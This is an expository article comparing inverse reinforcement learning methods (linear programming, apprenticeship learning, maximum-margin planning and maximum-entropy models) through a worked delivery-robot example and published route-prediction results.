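# Recovering reward functions from demonstrations: linear, maximum-entropy and ranking models compared

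## What it means to infer a reward from behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is the problem of working out what someone is trying to achieve from a record of what they did. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer supplies a reward function, which gives a number to each thing that can happen, and an algorithm searches by trial and error for the behaviour that collects the most reward. An IRL algorithm instead infers the reward function from the behaviour. Stuart Russell raised the problem in 1998, and *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) offered three algorithms for it. Economists had already studied nearly the same question for years, calling it dynamic discrete choice. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) traces how the two fields separately arrived at similar equations.

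### The forward problem

Most work on IRL describes a task as a Markov decision process, which has a set of states, a set of actions, and a transition rule that sets the probability of each next state given the current state and action. It also has a starting state (or a distribution over several), a reward function, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action, not on earlier ones.

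For example, suppose a delivery robot has to return to its charging dock. There are four states: the door of the building, the corridor, the yard and the dock. From the door, the robot can move to the corridor or the yard, and its next move from either takes it to the dock, where the task ends. The reward is 1 for entering the dock, 0 for entering the corridor and −0.5 for entering the yard, which is muddy. The discount factor γ is 0.9. Every move succeeds, but if the robot sometimes got stuck in the doorway, the transition rule would include the probability of that.

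The sequence door, corridor, dock is a trajectory, and its return is the discounted sum of its rewards, 0 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.9. The yard route has a return of −0.5 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.4. A policy gives the probability of each action in each state. The policy "always take the corridor" is optimal, and "always take the yard" has a regret of 0.5. A policy that gives each route a probability of 0.5 at the door has an expected return of 0.65.

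Value is the expected return from a state onward, and it is easy to confuse with reward. The yard and the corridor both have a value of 1, because the only reward still ahead from either is the one at the dock. The robot receives the penalty for mud when it enters the yard, so the penalty doesn't count toward the yard's value.

Nearly every method also uses a measure of how often a policy visits each state. Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, weight the probability of being in a state at step t by γ to the power t, then add these weighted probabilities over all steps to get a discounted visit count. Under the coin-tossing policy, the door has a count of 1, and the corridor and the yard have 0.45 each. Multiplying each state's count by the average reward for leaving it, then adding the results, gives the expected return. The door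 contributes −0.25, and the corridor and the yard each contribute 0.45 through the move into the dock, so the total is again 0.65. A policy affects expected return only through its visits to states and its choices there, so many IRL methods compare visit counts.

### The inverse problem

The learner now has everything in the example except the rewards, plus a set of recorded trajectories. Arora and Doshi (2018), in *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, define IRL as finding the reward function that best explains these trajectories, or the demonstrator's whole policy if the learner has it.

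Inferring a reward from behaviour requires an assumption about how reward produces behaviour, which *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (2025) calls the "model of behavior". A method might assume that the demonstrator is optimal, is optimal apart from some random error, or is only improving over time. The same recorded behaviour supports different rewards under each assumption, and most disagreements between methods result from this choice.

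Behaviour cloning copies the demonstrator without inferring a reward, by training a policy to predict the demonstrator's action in each recorded state. This is simpler, but when the policy runs, its own actions determine which states it visits. A small error takes it to a state the demonstrator never visited, where it has no examples to follow, and as *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) explains, the errors build up along the trajectory.

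The usual argument for recovering a reward is that it transfers to new conditions. Russell argues, and Arora and Doshi repeat, that even a slight change in the environment, such as noisier transitions, can make a learned policy useless while the reward stays the same. If builders close the corridor, a robot with the reward function can plan again, while one with a cloned policy still heads for the corridor. Economists want transfer so they can predict how people would respond to policies that haven't been tried. Denmark has long taxed new cars very heavily, with little variation over the years, so past data could not show directly what a lower tax would do. Rawat and Rust describe how Gillingham and colleagues (2022) estimated drivers' preferences under the existing tax and then computed what those drivers would do under others. The largest published application of IRL that Rawat and Rust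 know of is a 2024 system for Google Maps, which fitted a route-preference function with 360 million parameters to 110 million trips and improved a global measure of route quality by 16 to 24 per cent.

A reward can also be worth studying in itself. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) suggests that it may reveal the structure of a task in a way that a policy does not. A reward also makes it possible to outperform the demonstrator. A policy trained to copy demonstrations is limited by their quality, which Yu, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, give as a main reason for learning from reward. A clumsy demonstration may still show what the goal was, and an optimiser can then find a better way to reach it. *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations* (2019) set out to do this with demonstrations ranked from worse to better.

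All of these benefits depend on recovering something close to the right reward, and there are good reasons to doubt that this is possible. *Learning to Answer from Correct Demonstrations* (2025) calls the goal impossible from demonstrations alone, and harder than learning a good policy. The algorithm in Abbeel and Ng's *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2004) may never find the demonstrator's unknown reward, but it produces a policy that performs nearly as well as the demonstrator's under that reward. That is enough for someone who only wants the robot to do as well as its operator in the same building, but not for someone who wants to inspect the reward or transfer it to a new environment. Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, note that demonstrations from a single environment leave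 part of the reward undetermined, and that this part can matter as soon as the environment changes.

### Why there is no single answer

If the reward is zero everywhere, the corridor route, the yard route and sitting at the door until the battery dies all return 0. Every policy is then optimal, so a reward of zero is consistent with optimal behaviour whatever the demonstrator did. Jordan Alexander gives this example in The Gradient's *Learning from humans* (2018). It is still the standard illustration, and *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (2026) uses it to introduce the problem.

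A method can rule out the trivial zero reward by stipulation. Ng and Russell looked for a reward that separates the observed policy as sharply as possible from the alternatives, which the zero reward fails to do. Many more plausible rewards remain. If every recorded trajectory takes the corridor, the penalty for crossing mud could be 0.5 or 500, and an optimal demonstrator would behave the same way. This ambiguity could cause real harm if the corridor closes and the robot must decide whether to cross the muddy yard.

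Other ambiguities are harmless so long as the aim is a good policy. Doubling every reward changes no decision. Nor does potential shaping, which is less obvious. Choose any function Φ that assigns a number, the potential, to each state, with zero for states where the task ends. Then replace the reward R for moving from state s to state s′ by action a with

R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

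Ng, Harada and Russell proved in 1999 that potential-based shaping never changes which policies are optimal. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) extends this result. The 1999 result is easy to check in the robot example by giving the door a potential of 1, the yard 3, and the corridor and the dock 0.

| Move | Original reward | Shaped reward |
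|---|---|---|
| Door to corridor | 0 | 0 + 0.9 × 0 − 1 = −1 |
| Corridor to dock | 1 | 1 + 0.9 × 0 − 0 = 1 |
| Door to yard | −0.5 | −0.5 + 0.9 × 3 − 1 = 1.2 |
| Yard to dock | 1 | 1 + 0.9 × 0 − 3 = −2 |
| **Return by corridor** | 0.9 | −1 + 0.9 × 1 = −0.1 |
| **Return by yard** | 0.4 | 1.2 + 0.9 × (−2) = −0.6 |

Both returns have dropped by exactly 1, the potential of the door, so the corridor's return is still higher by 0.5. The return of a random policy is an average of these two, so it also drops by 1, and the ordering of all policies stays the same. This happens because each step adds the discounted potential of the state it enters and the next step subtracts the same amount, leaving only the terms at the two ends of the trajectory. The start contributes −Φ(door), which is the same for every policy. The end contributes the potential of the dock, discounted by the number of steps. The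 definition sets the dock's potential to zero because this term would otherwise depend on the length of the route and could change whether a short or a long route has the higher return.

The table shows how reading a reward function can give a person the wrong idea of the task. In the shaped column, entering the muddy yard looks like the best first move and entering the corridor looks like a mistake. A person looking at single numbers would conclude that the robot prefers mud, but an optimiser that adds up the rewards along whole routes still picks the corridor.

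### Optimal, noisy and exploratory demonstrations

In 2000, Ng and Russell assumed that demonstrations are optimal, meaning that in every state the demonstrator takes an action with the highest expected return. This assumption is simple but brittle, because a single suboptimal action can rule out every reward except trivial ones like zero.

A noisy demonstrator usually acts well but sometimes makes mistakes, with large mistakes rarer than small ones. The common model, the Boltzmann-rational policy, makes the probability of an action proportional to exp(βA), where A is the action's value minus that of the best action (so A is zero or negative) and β sets how reliable the demonstrator is. For the yard, A is −0.5, so the demonstrator takes the corridor 73 per cent of the time when β is 2 and more than 99 per cent of the time when β is 10. Under this model the zero reward no longer explains all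 behaviour, because it makes the two routes equally likely, and a demonstrator who takes the corridor nineteen times in twenty is strong evidence against it. Demonstrations still can't distinguish a reward from a shaped version of it, since shaping leaves the 0.5 gap between the routes unchanged.

The noise can be interpreted in different ways. Gleave and Toyer treat it as a way to model random mistakes. Rawat and Rust set out the economists' interpretation, in which the person may have made no mistake, and their choice looks random only because they saw something the observer did not.

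This second reading helps with exploratory demonstrations, in which the demonstrator has to search before reaching the goal. *Learning rewards from exploratory demonstrations using probabilistic temporal ranking* (Burke, Lu and colleagues, 2020) uses the example of an ultrasound scan for a tumour. The operator doesn't know where the tumour is, so they slide the probe about, adjust the pressure, and lose and recover the image before closing in on a clear view. Much of the recording therefore shows places without the tumour. The search may be the best anyone could do with what the operator knows, but the probe positions don't record that knowledge, so the search looks like error when compared with the shortest path to the tumour. Random errors tend to average out over many demonstrations, but searching can take every operator through the same uninformative regions. A method that treats frequent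 visits as a sign of value will then reward those regions, which is Burke and colleagues' criticism of maximum-entropy methods. An earlier version of the work, *Learning rewards for robotic ultrasound scanning using probabilistic temporal ranking*, uses a small grid world to compare demonstrators who knew the target and went straight to it with others who had to explore first.

### Two things called "linear"

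The word "linear" has two unrelated meanings in this literature.

In the older sense, the reward is linear in features. Abbeel and Ng assume that the demonstrator maximises a weighted sum of known features of the state, and the learner must find the weights. The robot's reward has this form, with one feature for entering the dock (weight 1) and one for entering the yard (weight −0.5). This linearity does not concern time, so the reward can rise and fall along a trajectory in any pattern the features produce.

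In the other sense, the score is linear in time. Angelov, Hristov and colleagues (2019), in *Composing Diverse Policies for Temporally Extended Tasks*, trained a neural network to predict how far through a demonstration an image occurs, from 0 for the first frame to 1 for the last. Burke and colleagues describe this as an assumption of "linearly increasing reward". The score is not linear in features, since a deep network computes it from pixels. Angelov and colleagues compare it to a value function, which is fair because it estimates closeness to the end rather than assigning rewards to individual moves.

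The two models treat the robot example very differently. Time-linear training labels the three moments of a corridor demonstration 0, 0.5 and 1, and it gives a demonstration through the yard the same labels. The mud doesn't affect the labels because they depend only on time. Roboticists still use these labels because they take no effort to produce. *Let the Mind Conceive, Let the Hand Achieve* (2026) takes progress labels for a robot's subtasks directly from the step number, sorted into eleven equal bins, without human labelling.

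### The families of models

Five families of model follow from these choices.

- A feature-linear model takes the reward to be a weighted sum of known features and looks for weights under which the demonstrator's behaviour does well against the alternatives.
- A maximum-entropy model takes a trajectory's probability to grow exponentially with its return and looks for the reward that makes the recorded trajectories most likely.
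- A time-linear model trains a score to climb in equal steps from the start of each demonstration to its end.
- Temporal ranking asks only that later moments usually score higher than earlier ones, and tolerates exceptions.
- Trajectory ranking learns from judgments that one whole trajectory, or one segment, is better than another.

A method can be both feature-linear and maximum-entropy, because the first term describes the form of the reward and the second describes how the demonstrator behaves given a reward. The basic version that Gleave and Toyer derive is both.

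## Rewards built as weighted sums of features

A feature-linear reward has the form

r(s) = w·φ(s) = w₁φ₁(s) + w₂φ₂(s) + … + wₖφₖ(s).

Here φ(s) is a list of k numbers, called features, that describe the state s, and w is a list of k weights. A feature might be whether a car is in the right lane or the distance to the next car ahead. A designer chooses the features, which can also describe actions or moves without changing the mathematics.

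The expected return of a policy π then takes a simple form. The weights are the same at every step, so they come outside the sum:

E[Σ γᵗ w·φ(sₜ)] = w·E[Σ γᵗ φ(sₜ)] = w·μ(π).

The list μ(π) contains the policy's discounted feature totals, which are the average amounts of each feature it accumulates, with later steps counting for less. The delivery robot has two features, one for the dock and one for the yard. The corridor route has totals of (0.9, 0) and the yard route has (0.9, 1), so the weights (1, −0.5) give returns of 0.9 and 0.4, as before. Two policies with the same totals have the same return under any weights, even if they behave differently.

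Linear rewards remain popular partly because they keep the computation feasible and any nonlinearity can go into the features, as Ng and Russell argued in 2000. *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions* (2026) repeats both points and adds that people can read the weights.

### Ng and Russell's linear program

*Maximum Likelihood Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Vroman, 2014) reviews three situations that Ng and Russell treated. In the easiest, there are few enough states to list, and the learner knows the transition rule and the expert's whole policy ("expert" is the field's usual word for the demonstrator). Features are unnecessary here because each state can have its own unknown reward R(s).

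The method starts from what must be true of R if the expert's policy is optimal. Oh, in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, derives the condition from the Bellman equation, which splits the value of an action into the reward now and the discounted value of wherever the action leads:

Q(s, a) = R(s) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′).

R(s) is the same for every action, so it drops out when we compare actions. The expert's action a\* is therefore optimal exactly when

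Σ P(s′ | s, a\*) V(s′) ≥ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′) for every other action a,

and the policy is optimal when this holds in every state. V is the value under the expert's own policy. Since the learner has that policy, it can write each V(s′) as a sum of the unknown rewards multiplied by known visit counts, which makes every inequality linear in R.

A reward of zero satisfies all of these inequalities, so Ng and Russell needed a way to choose among the solutions. They maximised

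Σₛ [Q(s, a\*) − max Q(s, a)] − λ Σₛ |R(s)|,

where the maximum is over the actions other than a\*. The first part, as Arora and Doshi describe it, is the gap between the expert's action and the next best, added up over all states. The second part penalises large rewards, and λ sets how heavily. A cap on the size of each R(s) is also necessary, because otherwise doubling a reward with a positive score would always double the score. With a few extra variables to handle the maximum and the absolute values, this becomes a linear program, a type of problem that standard software solves well. The number of constraints grows with the number of states times the number of actions, which Cevher, in *Theory and Methods for Reinforcement Learning*, lists as an obstacle.

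In the robot example, suppose that rewards belong to states, the cap is 1, and the only choice is at the door, where the expert takes the corridor. The dock is worth the same by either route, so the gap at the door is 0.9 × (R(corridor) − R(yard)). For any λ below 0.9, the program gives the corridor a reward of 1, the yard −1, and the door and the dock 0. For any λ above 0.9, it gives every state 0. The dock gets no reward, even though it was the point of the trip, because none of the expert's choices depended on it. The cap sets the size of the penalty for mud.

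When there are too many states to list, Ng and Russell write the reward as a weighted sum of features and solve for the weights. In Brown University's (2024) version, the program checks the inequalities at a sample of states and penalises violations rather than forbidding them, since there may be no weights that satisfy them all. In the hardest setting, the learner has only recorded trajectories. It starts with a random policy and improves the weights by solving a series of linear programs, using returns estimated from the recordings. Vroman lists three test problems: a five-by-five grid, a continuous version of it, and the "mountain car", a standard exercise in which a weak car must rock back and forth to climb a hill. Brown University calls the algorithm "not very practical/efficient" but an important first step.

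### Abbeel and Ng's algorithm

Abbeel and Ng kept alternating between weights and policies, but changed the goal to matching the learner's feature totals to the expert's. In their algorithm, the weights are only a way to achieve that match.

1. Add up the discounted features along each demonstration and average the results, which gives an estimate of the expert's totals, μ_E. Pick any starting policy and compute its totals too.
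2. Find the weights under which the expert's return exceeds the return of every policy found so far by the largest possible margin t. The length of w, written ‖w‖ (the square root of the sum of the squared weights), may be at most 1.
3. If t is no larger than a chosen tolerance ε, stop.
4. Otherwise, use reinforcement learning to find the best policy for these weights, compute its totals, add it to the list and return to step 2.

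Step 2 is the same calculation that a support vector machine, a standard classifier, uses to separate two groups of points. Arbital's *Apprenticeship learning and mimicry* describes the "reward" as a classifier that separates the expert from the learner's attempts. Abbeel and Ng also give a version that doesn't need a support vector machine solver. It sets w to the difference between the expert's totals and a point computed from the policies found so far, and it converged slightly faster in their grid-world test.

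Suppose the robot can also stay at the door, which has totals of (0, 0), and that the starting policy is the yard route, with (0.9, 1). The expert's totals are (0.9, 0). The expert and the yard route differ only in mud, so the first weights are 0 for the dock and −1 for the yard. Under these weights, staying at the door scores the same as taking the corridor. If the solver returns staying at the door, the next weights must separate the expert from both that policy and the yard route, which gives about 0.74 for the dock and −0.67 for the yard. The best policy is now the corridor route, which matches the expert's totals exactly, so the algorithm stops.

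The learned reward is wrong even though the behaviour is right. The penalty for mud is half the size of the reward for docking in the true reward, but nine-tenths in the learned one. The learned ratio depends on which bad policies the algorithm tried.

### What the guarantee covers

If w\* is the true list of weights, the gap in return between the learner's policy π and the expert is

|w\*·μ(π) − w\*·μ_E| = |w\*·(μ(π) − μ_E)| ≤ ‖w\*‖ × ‖μ(π) − μ_E‖.

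The last step uses the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality: the dot product of two vectors is at most the product of their lengths. Suppose the two features are the share of trips through the corridor and the share through the yard, without discounting. The expert's totals are (0.8, 0.2) and the learner's are (0.79, 0.21). The difference is (−0.01, 0.01), which has length √(0.0001 + 0.0001), or about 0.014. If ‖w\*‖ is at most 1, the learner's return is within about 0.014 of the expert's.

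Weights of about 0.71 for the corridor and −0.71 for the yard would produce the full gap of 0.014, while equal weights would produce no gap. The learner doesn't need to know which weights are true, because the inequality holds for all of them. But their scale matters, because weights a hundred times larger would allow a gap of 1.4. Abbeel and Ng fix the scale by assuming that the absolute values of the true weights add up to at most 1.

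The guarantee covers only performance and, as Rawat and Rust also point out, doesn't identify w. The learner also reproduces the expert's mistakes. If the expert in this example went through the yard by accident on a fifth of the trips, a learner with matching totals goes through it just as often. Arora and Doshi describe a variant that treats the problem as a game. The learner picks a policy to maximise its advantage over the expert, and an adversary picks the weights that minimise this advantage. The learner can do better than the expert when some policy beats the expert under all the weights allowed to the adversary.

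The result may also be a mixture of policies. Always taking the corridor gives totals of (1, 0), and always taking the yard gives (0, 1). Unless the two weights are equal, reinforcement learning returns one of these two policies, and neither is close to (0.8, 0.2). Abbeel and Ng therefore choose between them at random before each trip, taking the corridor with probability 0.8, and follow the chosen policy to the end. With k features, a mixture never needs more than k + 1 policies. Alternatively, a person can inspect the list of policies and pick one. At least one policy on the list is guaranteed to be at most ε worse than the expert, but which one depends on the true weights, which are unknown.

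Mixtures are awkward to deploy because the robot may behave quite differently from one trip to the next. *Apprenticeship learning using linear programming* (Syed, Bowling and Schapire, 2008) introduced a method that computes a single policy whose action probabilities depend only on the current state, and that ran up to a hundred times faster than earlier methods. Many policies can still match the same feature totals. Abbeel and Ng give no principled reason to prefer one of them, whereas maximum-entropy methods choose the most random one.

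So far the calculation has treated the expert's totals as exact. To allow for estimating them, Abbeel and Ng proved that

m ≥ 2k / (ε(1 − γ))² × ln(2k/δ)

demonstrations are enough for the guarantee to hold with probability 1 − δ. With two features, γ = 0.9, ε = 0.1 and 95 per cent confidence, m is about 175,000. This is a worst-case figure, and its main attraction is that the number of states doesn't appear in it.

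In practice, the algorithm needed far less data. One test used a grid of 128 by 128 cells, divided into 64 regions with one feature each. Only a few regions had rewards, and 30 per cent of moves went in a random direction. The algorithm came close to the expert's performance after only a few demonstrations. A learner that copied the expert's action in cells the expert had visited, and moved at random elsewhere, needed many more.

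In the second test, one of the two researchers drove a simulated car for two minutes in each of five styles, including one that aimed to hit as many cars as possible. Judged by eye, the learned policies reproduced all five. The weights mostly made sense. Collisions had a weight of −0.077 for the careful style and 0.234 for the style that sought them out. However, in a style that kept to the right-hand verge except when there were cars to hit, the weights did not reflect how the driver divided the time. The driver spent 71 per cent of it on the verge and 29 per cent in the right lane, yet the two weights were almost equal (0.056 and 0.059). Nobody had written down a true reward for these styles, so Abbeel and Ng could not measure how much return the learned policies lost.

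### Maximum-margin planning

In *Maximum Margin Planning*, Ratliff, Bagnell and Zinkevich (2006) wanted a robot to learn from example paths on several maps and then plan on new ones. Outdoor robots often had one system that detected slopes, buildings and vegetation, and another that found the lowest-cost path across a map. Engineers set the costs by hand, through much trial and error. Maximum-margin planning instead learns the costs as a weighted sum of the map's features, where cost is negative reward.

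For each example path y_E and every alternative path y on the same map, the weights should satisfy

w·f(y_E) ≥ w·f(y) + L(y),

where f gives a path's feature totals and L measures how far it departs from the example. L might count the map cells that the path visits and the teacher's path does not. A path with ten stray cells must then score at least ten points below the teacher's, while a path with one stray cell need only score one point below. Among the weights that satisfy these conditions, the method picks the shortest w. It also allows violations at a price, because there may be no weights that explain every example.

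This rules out a reward of zero and fixes the size of the mud penalty in the robot example. The yard route has one stray state, so if the method allows no violations, the shortest w has a penalty of exactly 1. That number comes from the designer's choice of L, not from the demonstrations.

A map has too many paths to check one by one, but each update needs only the worst violation. To find it, the algorithm adds L to the current reward, which raises the reward for straying from the teacher's path, and runs an ordinary path planner. It then raises the weights of features that are more common on the teacher's path than on the planner's, lowers the weights of those that are less common, shrinks all the weights slightly, and repeats. Each round requires only one planning run per map, so the method can use any fast planner.

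Ratliff and colleagues trained the algorithm on satellite images with one example path at a time. After an example that followed a road, the planner followed roads in a part of the map it had not seen, and after one that kept to the trees, it kept to the trees there too. On a second map, made from a helicopter's laser scans, they compared the algorithm with a classifier that predicted the teacher's next step. The classifier predicted 70 to 85 per cent of steps correctly, but its complete paths were poor. Costs assigned by a person, who labelled regions as low, medium or high, also led to worse paths than the algorithm's, even though the cost map looked sensible.

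Ratliff and colleagues consider matching feature totals a strong requirement, because it means performing nearly as well as the expert under every linear reward. Their method only requires the planner's best path to resemble the expert's, and it does not assume that the expert has a reward function. This suits route planning, where the costs only have to produce good paths, but it gives even less reason to interpret the learned weights as the expert's preferences.

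### Missing features

Abbeel and Ng's guarantee fails if the feature list leaves out something the expert cares about. Suppose the robot's only feature is entering the dock. Both routes then have a total of 0.9, so a learner that always drives through the yard matches the expert's total but still loses 0.5 on every trip, or 500 if that were the true penalty for mud.

Abbeel and Ng say that performance degrades gracefully when the true reward is not exactly a weighted sum of the features. If the true reward is w·φ(s) plus a remainder that never exceeds e in absolute value, the extra loss is at most proportional to e. This bound is reassuring only when e is small, because the remainder can favour the expert and count against the learner at every step. The extra loss could then reach 2e/(1 − γ), or 20e when γ is 0.9.

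The feature list can also omit a combination of features that the reward depends on. Vroman tested an expert rewarded only on squares that were both red and striped. Separate weights for "red" and "striped" can't represent this reward. If their sum is positive, at least one of them is positive, so squares with only that property are rewarded too. Adding a third feature for "red and striped" solves the problem, but the designer has to anticipate the need for it.

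Designers can also choose a feature that is too coarse. If a car's position runs from 0 on the left to 1 on the right, an expert who stays in the middle averages 0.5, but so does a mixture of policies that drives on the far left for half its trips and on the far right for the other half. Abbeel and Ng avoided this in the driving test by giving each lane its own feature. Giving every state and action its own feature would leave nothing out, but the number of demonstrations in their bound rises with the number of features, and the learner could no longer apply what it learned in one state to another.

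Robotics researchers still work on this problem with feature-linear rewards. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) deals with listed features that the demonstrations reveal little about. A feature that the person deliberately controls takes similar values in every demonstration, whereas one they neglect varies widely. Wide variation could also mean that the person doesn't care about the feature, so there is good reason to ask before assigning it a weight. The robot looks for features that vary, says in plain language which ones it is unsure about, and asks for demonstrations that address them. This recovered the reward better than asking at random or just collecting more demonstrations.

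*Asking Smarter Questions* (2026) uses the same signal to direct people's attention when they compare trajectories. Its reward is w·φ(s) with ‖w‖ at most 1, the same limit as in Abbeel and Ng's 2004 algorithm, and it assumes that the candidate features are available. *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026) drops that assumption and revises the feature list, using spoken or written corrections to work out which features matter and demonstrations to work out how much.

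Tran, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Multi-Task Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, learn the features instead of starting from a supplied list. They pool the behaviour of many agents in the same environment, learn a small set of shared functions from it, and model each agent's reward as its own weighted sum of those functions. With 128 agents, this was up to 13 times faster than fitting each agent separately, because the slow calculations depend on the number of shared functions, not the number of agents. The shared functions have no names like "mud" or "right lane", so their weights are harder to interpret than those on features a designer chose.

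## Maximum-entropy reward models

In *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008) chose the most random of the many policies that match an expert's feature totals. Entropy, the measure of randomness, is zero when one outcome is certain and highest when all outcomes are equally likely. Any less random policy would favour some trajectories without support from the feature totals.

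### Deriving the model

Suppose for now that every action has a certain outcome, so a trajectory depends only on the demonstrator's choices. Let P(τ) be the probability of a trajectory τ, f(τ) its feature totals without discounting, and f_E the average totals in the demonstrations. The problem is to maximise the entropy

−Σ P(τ) log P(τ)

while keeping Σ P(τ) f(τ) = f_E and Σ P(τ) = 1, where each sum runs over all trajectories.

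The standard way to maximise under constraints is to introduce a number, called a Lagrange multiplier, for each constraint. Let w be the list of multipliers for the features and ν the multiplier for the total probability. At the maximum, the derivative with respect to each P(τ) is zero:

−log P(τ) − 1 + w·f(τ) + ν = 0.

Solving for P(τ) gives

P(τ) = exp(w·f(τ)) / Z(w),

where Z(w) is the sum of exp(w·f(τ)) over all trajectories, which makes the probabilities add up to 1.

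The exponent w·f(τ) is the trajectory's return under a feature-linear reward with weights w. Trajectories with equal returns are therefore equally likely, and each extra unit of return multiplies the probability by e (about 2.72). The derivation doesn't assume that the demonstrator has a reward, since the weights appear only as multipliers for the matching constraints. To interpret the weights as preferences, we have to assume that the demonstrator chooses trajectories with these probabilities.

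### An example with three routes

Suppose a driver can take three routes, with returns of 2, 1 and 0. The exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which add up to 11.11, so the probabilities are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09.

IRL does this calculation in reverse. Suppose another driver takes the three routes on 70, 20 and 10 per cent of trips. Z cancels when we divide one share by another, so the difference in return between two routes is the logarithm of the ratio of their shares. The most popular route is worth ln 7 = 1.95 more than the least popular, and the middle one is worth ln 2 = 0.69 more. We can recover only differences, because adding 5 to every return would leave the shares unchanged. The scale is also a convention, because the model fixes the demonstrator's reliability β at 1. If two drivers have the same tastes but one is more consistent, the consistent driver's inferred rewards are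 larger.

This model infers reward only from how often demonstrators choose each option. If drivers take one route seven times as often as another, it gets 1.95 more reward, even if they do so because they have never heard of the other one, so the model can go wrong on exploratory demonstrations. Pooling demonstrations from several imperfect demonstrators is also difficult. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) describes the usual baseline, which gives each demonstrator a separate β before fitting the reward.

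### Fitting the weights

The average log-probability of the demonstrations is

L(w) = w·f_E − log Z(w).

The derivative of log Z(w) is Σ P(τ) f(τ), the totals that the model expects, so the gradient of L is

f_E − Σ P(τ) f(τ),

or observed feature totals minus expected ones. If the demonstrations contain more of a feature than the model expects, its weight goes up. The gradient is zero when the totals match, so Abbeel and Ng's performance guarantee applies to the fitted policy. When outcomes are certain, L has no false peaks in which an optimiser could get stuck.

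The expected totals are hard to compute because the number of trajectories grows exponentially with their length. Ziebart and colleagues avoid listing every trajectory by making two passes over the states.

The backward pass starts at the end of the task and computes a "soft" value for each state,

V(s) = log Σ exp(r(s, a) + V(s′)),

where the sum runs over the actions available in s, and s′ is the state that action a leads to. Ordinary planning would take the largest of the terms r + V(s′). The logarithm of the summed exponentials is a little larger than that maximum, and it exceeds it by more when several actions are nearly as good as the best. The policy is then

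π(a | s) = exp(r(s, a) + V(s′) − V(s)).

The forward pass places a probability of 1 on the starting state, moves that probability forward one step at a time under this policy, and adds up the expected visits to each state. Multiplying these visits by the features gives the expected feature totals.

In the delivery robot example, without discounting, the dock has a value of 0 and the corridor and the yard each have a value of 1. At the door, the corridor scores 0 + 1 = 1 and the yard scores −0.5 + 1 = 0.5, so the door's value is log(e¹ + e^0.5) = 1.47. The policy takes the corridor with probability exp(1 − 1.47) = 0.62 and the yard with probability 0.38. The forward pass gives one expected visit to the door, 0.62 to the corridor, 0.38 to the yard and one to the dock.

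If the recorded trips used the yard 10 per cent of the time, the gradient for mud is 0.10 − 0.38 = −0.28, so the next update increases the penalty. The updates stop at a penalty of ln 9, or about 2.2, where the model also predicts 10 per cent. The gradient for docking is always zero, because every trip ends at the dock whatever its reward. If no recorded trip used the yard, the penalty for mud would grow without limit. Regularization, which discourages large weights, prevents this, but the size of the mud penalty then depends partly on the strength of the regularization.

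Loops can also make Z infinite, because they allow infinitely many trajectories. Ziebart and colleagues point out that this can happen even when every reward is negative. Suppose a junction has two loops that return to it, each with a reward of −0.5. Trajectories with one more lap together add 2 × e^−0.5 ≈ 1.21 times as much to Z, so the sum diverges. Limiting the length of trajectories avoids the problem.

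Researchers still fit rewards this way. *Reconstructing Fraudulent Strategies in Online Payments via Interpretable Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) applies the method to payment fraud. It estimates the expected totals from sampled behaviour and alternates between updating the reward and the policy.

### Tests on road networks

Ziebart and colleagues tested the model on more than 100,000 miles of GPS records from 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh. The road network had over 300,000 segments, and 22 features described a path by its road types, speeds, lane counts and turns. They trained the model on a fifth of the usable trips and predicted routes for the other 7,403 from their starts and destinations. To save time and limit loops, they considered only a set of reasonably good paths.

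| Method | Distance shared with the driver's route | Trips at least 90 per cent matched |
|---|---|---|
| Fastest route | 72.4% | 43.1% |
| Maximum-margin planning | 75.3% | 46.6% |
| Noisy choice at each junction (better of two versions) | 77.7% | 50.8% |
| Maximum entropy | 78.8% | 53.0% |

The noisy-choice model, or Boltzmann-rational policy, values each action as if the driver will act optimally afterwards. It differs from the maximum-entropy model when routes branch unevenly. Suppose three equally good routes lead from A to B, and two of them share a road before they fork. The noisy-choice model splits the probability equally at each junction, so the routes get 50, 25 and 25 per cent. The maximum-entropy model gives each route a third. Ziebart and colleagues argue for the equal split because under the noisy-choice model the best route may not be the most likely one.

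However, the equal split makes the learned reward depend on how finely the designer divides up the options. Suppose the two routes that fork are really one road that the map divides into two lanes. Redrawing them as a single route would change the road's predicted share from two-thirds to a half without any change in the driving. Economists call this the red-bus/blue-bus problem.

*Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* (Barnes, Abueg and colleagues, 2024) compared the same families of model on far more data. With a small linear reward, maximum-margin planning exactly predicted 42.4 per cent of driving routes in nine metropolitan areas, and maximum entropy predicted 45.2 per cent. With a much larger linear reward that could adjust individual road segments, they predicted 48.5 and 49.2 per cent. Enlarging the reward helped more than changing the model of behaviour,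 and nearly closed the gap between the two models.

One of the segment adjustments shows the danger of reading the reward as a preference. A road in Nottingham had a gate that was always open, but the map wrongly marked the road as private, which gave it a high cost. People drove through anyway, so training gave the gated segment a large positive reward. This improved the routes by cancelling the map's error, but it did not mean that drivers had a preference for the gate.

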